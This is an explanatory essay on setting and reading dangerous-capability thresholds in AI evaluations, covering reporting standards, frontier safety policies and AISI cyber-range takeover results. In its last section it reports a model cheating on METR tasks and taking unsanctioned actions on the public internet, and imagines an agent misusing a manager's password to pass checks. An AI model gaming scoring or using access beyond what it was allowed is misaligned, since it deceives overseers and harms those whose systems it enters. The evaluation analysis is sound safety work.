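*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under one of its 28 criteria, developers should report which scores would "rule in" a dangerous capability, giving high confidence that the model has it at a concerning level, and which would "rule out" the capability, giving high confidence that it doesn't. A score between the two thresholds is inconclusive by itself, so the developer needs other evidence.

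Their worked example is a multiple-choice test about fixing problems in laboratory experiments, on which people with a science undergraduate's knowledge score 60%. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so the developer can rule out expert-level ability if a model scores below 60%. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence of that ability and leads to further testing, so the test has a rule-out mark but no rule-in mark.

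Bayes' rule shows why one test rarely serves both purposes. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the capability. The pass rates below are invented.

| Test | Chance of passing with the capability | Chance of passing without it | Probability of the capability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Hard | 40% | 1% | 94% | 21% |

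A model that fails the easy test almost certainly lacks the capability, and one that passes the hard test almost certainly has it. The developer learns little if the model passes the easy test or fails the hard one.

The 60% mark needs a margin too. If the test had 48 questions, a model with a true score of exactly 60% would have a standard error of seven points and would score below the mark about half the time. A developer who wanted 95% confidence that the true score was below 60% would need a result of about 48% or less.

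McCaslin and colleagues want developers to choose these ranges before running the test, because that promotes impartiality, and to report whether they did. Suppose a model scores 63% a week before its planned release. A team that hadn't set a mark could sincerely decide that 65% was right, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the score had influenced the choice. A mark chosen in advance may still be wrong, but the team has to explain any change to it.

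Under the standard, a report should also state which safeguards were active during the test. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon will score zero, which understates the danger if someone later finds a way around the refusals. Other criteria cover how long the evaluators had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 otherwise. The points measure only how well a developer reports its tests, so a report on a dangerous model could still earn full points.

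### What makes a threshold usable

Gekker and colleagues would start from the decision, work out who might cause harm and how, identify the ability those people lack, and only then set a threshold. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that employees of a power or water company might use to attack their employer. These employees can already program and know the systems, so a model adds little danger if any basic security product would stop the malicious code it writes. The threshold is therefore the ability to spread through the company's network with a good chance that standard security products won't detect it.

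They ask three things of a threshold:

- It should be reasonably convenient to measure. An expert, at least, should be able to tell what a phrase like "high-school level" means for the ability in question.
- It should correspond closely to the threat, so that there is a good reason to think that reaching it makes the harm more likely.
- It should be easy to resolve. Experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model has exceeded it.

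Because of the last requirement, they want evaluators to agree on the threshold while designing the test. A dispute then is much less damaging than one over the final results.

Numbers and descriptions tend to fail these requirements in opposite ways. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that regulators have used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds such a threshold, but the number corresponds only loosely to any particular threat. A description such as "can attack well-defended targets without human help" corresponds closely to the threat, but people can easily disagree about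 whether a model fits it. Educational testers would call such a description a performance standard that still lacks a pass mark.

### How three developers apply their thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all tie stronger security and limits on release to capability thresholds, and have mostly written those thresholds as descriptions.

OpenAI's policy has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI considers a model Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. In the April 2025 version of the policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

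OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Preliminary results for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, were strong enough that the company could not rule out Critical, the highest threshold in its policy. It strengthened the safeguards, and in its own tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. In November 2026, OpenAI stated in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, that both of its GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra, but in response to the rating it tightened the limits on risky cybersecurity help and reserved a more permissive version for security professionals it had approved.

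Experts who tested GPT-6 Astra came to different conclusions about whether it could attack "hardened" targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on two sets of tasks and could find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI later found that the same model could take over a network that AISI had hardened. Both findings could easily be right, since the two groups used different targets and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how much protection a target needs. The threshold therefore doesn't meet Gekker and colleagues' third requirement. The disagreement mattered less because OpenAI had already acted on the weaker finding that it couldn't rule the capability out.

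In the policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, Anthropic's thresholds were also descriptions. A model that reached one needed the safeguards of a higher "AI Safety Level", such as ASL-3. Anthropic had set no threshold for some other worrying capabilities, because it didn't yet know where to set one or what safeguards it should trigger. It planned to keep assessing those risks and to decide in a later version of the policy. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, taking outside evaluators' findings into account when they were available. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but it had not established that it had.

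As of 2025, Google DeepMind's policy described "Critical Capability Levels" in words. The company also set lower alert thresholds on its own tests, so that a model would trigger a response before reaching a critical level. That year Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though DeepMind judged that it hadn't reached the critical level. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. An alert threshold is a guard band on the cautious side, which allows for measurement error and gives the developer time to prepare.

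### Fixed marks or overall judgment?

Fixing a pass mark in advance commits a developer to a standard before it knows which result would suit it. Outsiders can compare the published score with the published mark and ask how the developer responded. They have much less to check if the company's leaders weigh all the evidence together instead of using a fixed mark. Leaders who want to release a model can dismiss a high score on the grounds that the test was unrealistic, and they have no reason to question a low score in the same way.

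The main argument for overall judgment is that tests go out of date. By the time AISI had tested GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks in the hacking suite on every attempt, even under the token limit. A test on which the best models get full marks can't show which of them is more dangerous. Six tasks are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. Full marks are compatible with a true success rate on tasks of that kind as low as 61%, because a model with that rate would complete all six about 5% of the time. AISI warns against reading any one benchmark result as a precise measure, and says that its trend doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

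*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends using other evidence alongside thresholds, such as how the model behaves, how its developer governs it and whether outsiders can audit it. It also recommends keeping these kinds of evidence separate, because a single safety score hides the reasons behind it.

Test saturation is a weaker objection to rule-out marks than to rule-in marks. A model with a perfect score on an easy test has not met the rule-out mark, so the developer has to add safeguards or find a harder test, however old the current one is. OpenAI followed this pattern with GPT-6 Astra, as did Anthropic with Claude Opus 4. The drawback is that all strong models get the safeguards until someone builds a test hard enough to show which ones need them. When a model scores between the two marks, judgment is hard to avoid, but the developer can at least publish its reasons.

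### Counting steps or counting takeovers

AISI tests models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network. AISI divides the attack on it into 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. An evaluator can record how many steps a model completed or only whether it took over the whole network.

| Model | Full takeovers | Average steps completed |
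|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |

Opus 4.6 failed to take over the network in all ten attempts, the same result as a model that can't complete the first step. But ten failures are weak evidence of inability, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. The number of steps completed adds a good deal of evidence. Suppose that the steps must be completed in order, that all are equally hard, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. A model that completes 16 steps on average then has about a 95.3% chance of completing each step it tries, so it would complete all 32 in about a fifth of its attempts (0.953³² = 0.21). On those assumptions, Opus 4.6 was already close to taking over the network and was somewhat unlucky not to.

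The steps probably weren't equally hard, though. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its ten attempts, and the three takeovers account for 96 of them. Its seven other attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6 managed. This pattern would make sense if Opus 4.6 never got past an obstacle somewhere near the middle, while Mythos Preview sometimes did and could then finish the attack. An evaluator could have seen from the step count that half of the attack was within reach, but not that the other half would follow so quickly.

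Where a model gets stuck can be more informative than how far it got. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that this failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before them. A later version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

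The hardest range so far is Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find and use a way into a company network when nobody has deliberately planted one. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) is the source for the times and costs.

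| Model | Full takeovers | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Step counts are harder to use as a warning here. AISI planted no route, so it couldn't list the steps of the attack in advance, as it could for The Last Ones. Evaluators could count milestones that any successful attack has to reach, but a model might be close to discovering a route without having reached any of them. Sol's score of zero probably didn't falsely reassure anyone, because models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, according to Thesis9.

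Narrower tests did give some warning, because they showed that Sol already had most of the component skills. On Irregular's individual challenges, it averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both, gains of 6 and 15 points, and took over Zero Energy in every completed run, which Sol had never done. Such a jump is expected when success requires many steps in a row, although the two tests differ too much to show that this was the cause.

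A low success rate can also be alarming, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Pass@k is therefore a better measure of the danger than the average success rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports low success rates on its hardest benchmark, but each success meant that the model had compromised a current, commonly used system. Irregular nevertheless concluded that Sol had not reached a new threshold, because GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws. This norm-referenced judgment shows that Sol added little to the existing danger, which is useful for deciding whether to release it, but it doesn't show that the danger was small.

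Both Astra models took over the network every time, so steps and takeovers don't distinguish them. They still differ in time and cost, as GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less.

According to AISI, the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's Critical rating. They are good evidence for ruling the capability in, although nobody was defending the network during the test and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, as if they already had a foothold inside. Sol's result is much weaker evidence for ruling the capability out because, as AISI notes, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Step counts would therefore work best as an alert threshold that prompts a developer to prepare, and full takeovers as the threshold for ruling the capability in.

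### When the work is finished but the agent broke a rule

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while trying to complete a task on one of AISI's ranges, took actions on the public internet that AISI considered unsanctioned. Evaluators have to decide how such actions affect the score.

Suppose the reconciliation agent can't find a bank statement, so it logs in to the bank with a manager's password it found in an email. The workbook then passes all ten checks. If the company deducts 20 points for the violation, the workbook scores 80% and still passes if the pass mark is 80%. Under a veto, the workbook fails however good the accounts are.

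When the score will decide whether to trust the agent with the work, a serious violation should mean an automatic fail, as with any other must-pass criterion. Accurate accounts don't make up for misusing a password. A deduction may also be smaller than the number of points the agent gains by breaking the rule. If the agent loses 20 points for the violation but avoids losing 25 for a missing statement, it ends up five points ahead. Deductions make more sense for minor breaches that a manager would weigh against good work, such as saving a file in the wrong folder.

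But a veto can give the wrong answer when the question is how capable a model is. METR (2026) found so many cheating attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol that its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended mainly on how it counted them:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
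| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense when measuring how much honest work a model can do. When measuring how dangerous the model is, it could produce a false fail, because an attacker wouldn't mind if the model broke the rules. But counting every cheat as a success would produce false passes, because a model that has only tricked the scoring program hasn't shown that it can do the task. An evaluator should therefore record separately what the model achieved and which rules it broke, so that people can use the record relevant to their decision.

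A separate record also shows rare violations that can be hard to see in an average. If an agent reconciles 100 workbooks perfectly but misuses a password in one, its average score is still 99.8% with a 20-point deduction, or 99% with a veto. The company should count serious violations across the whole trial and decide beforehand how many it will tolerate, which for password misuse is presumably none. Even a clean record over 100 workbooks isn't conclusive, because an agent that breaks the rule 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing one. To rule out a 1% violation rate with the same confidence, the company would need about 300 workbooks without a violation.
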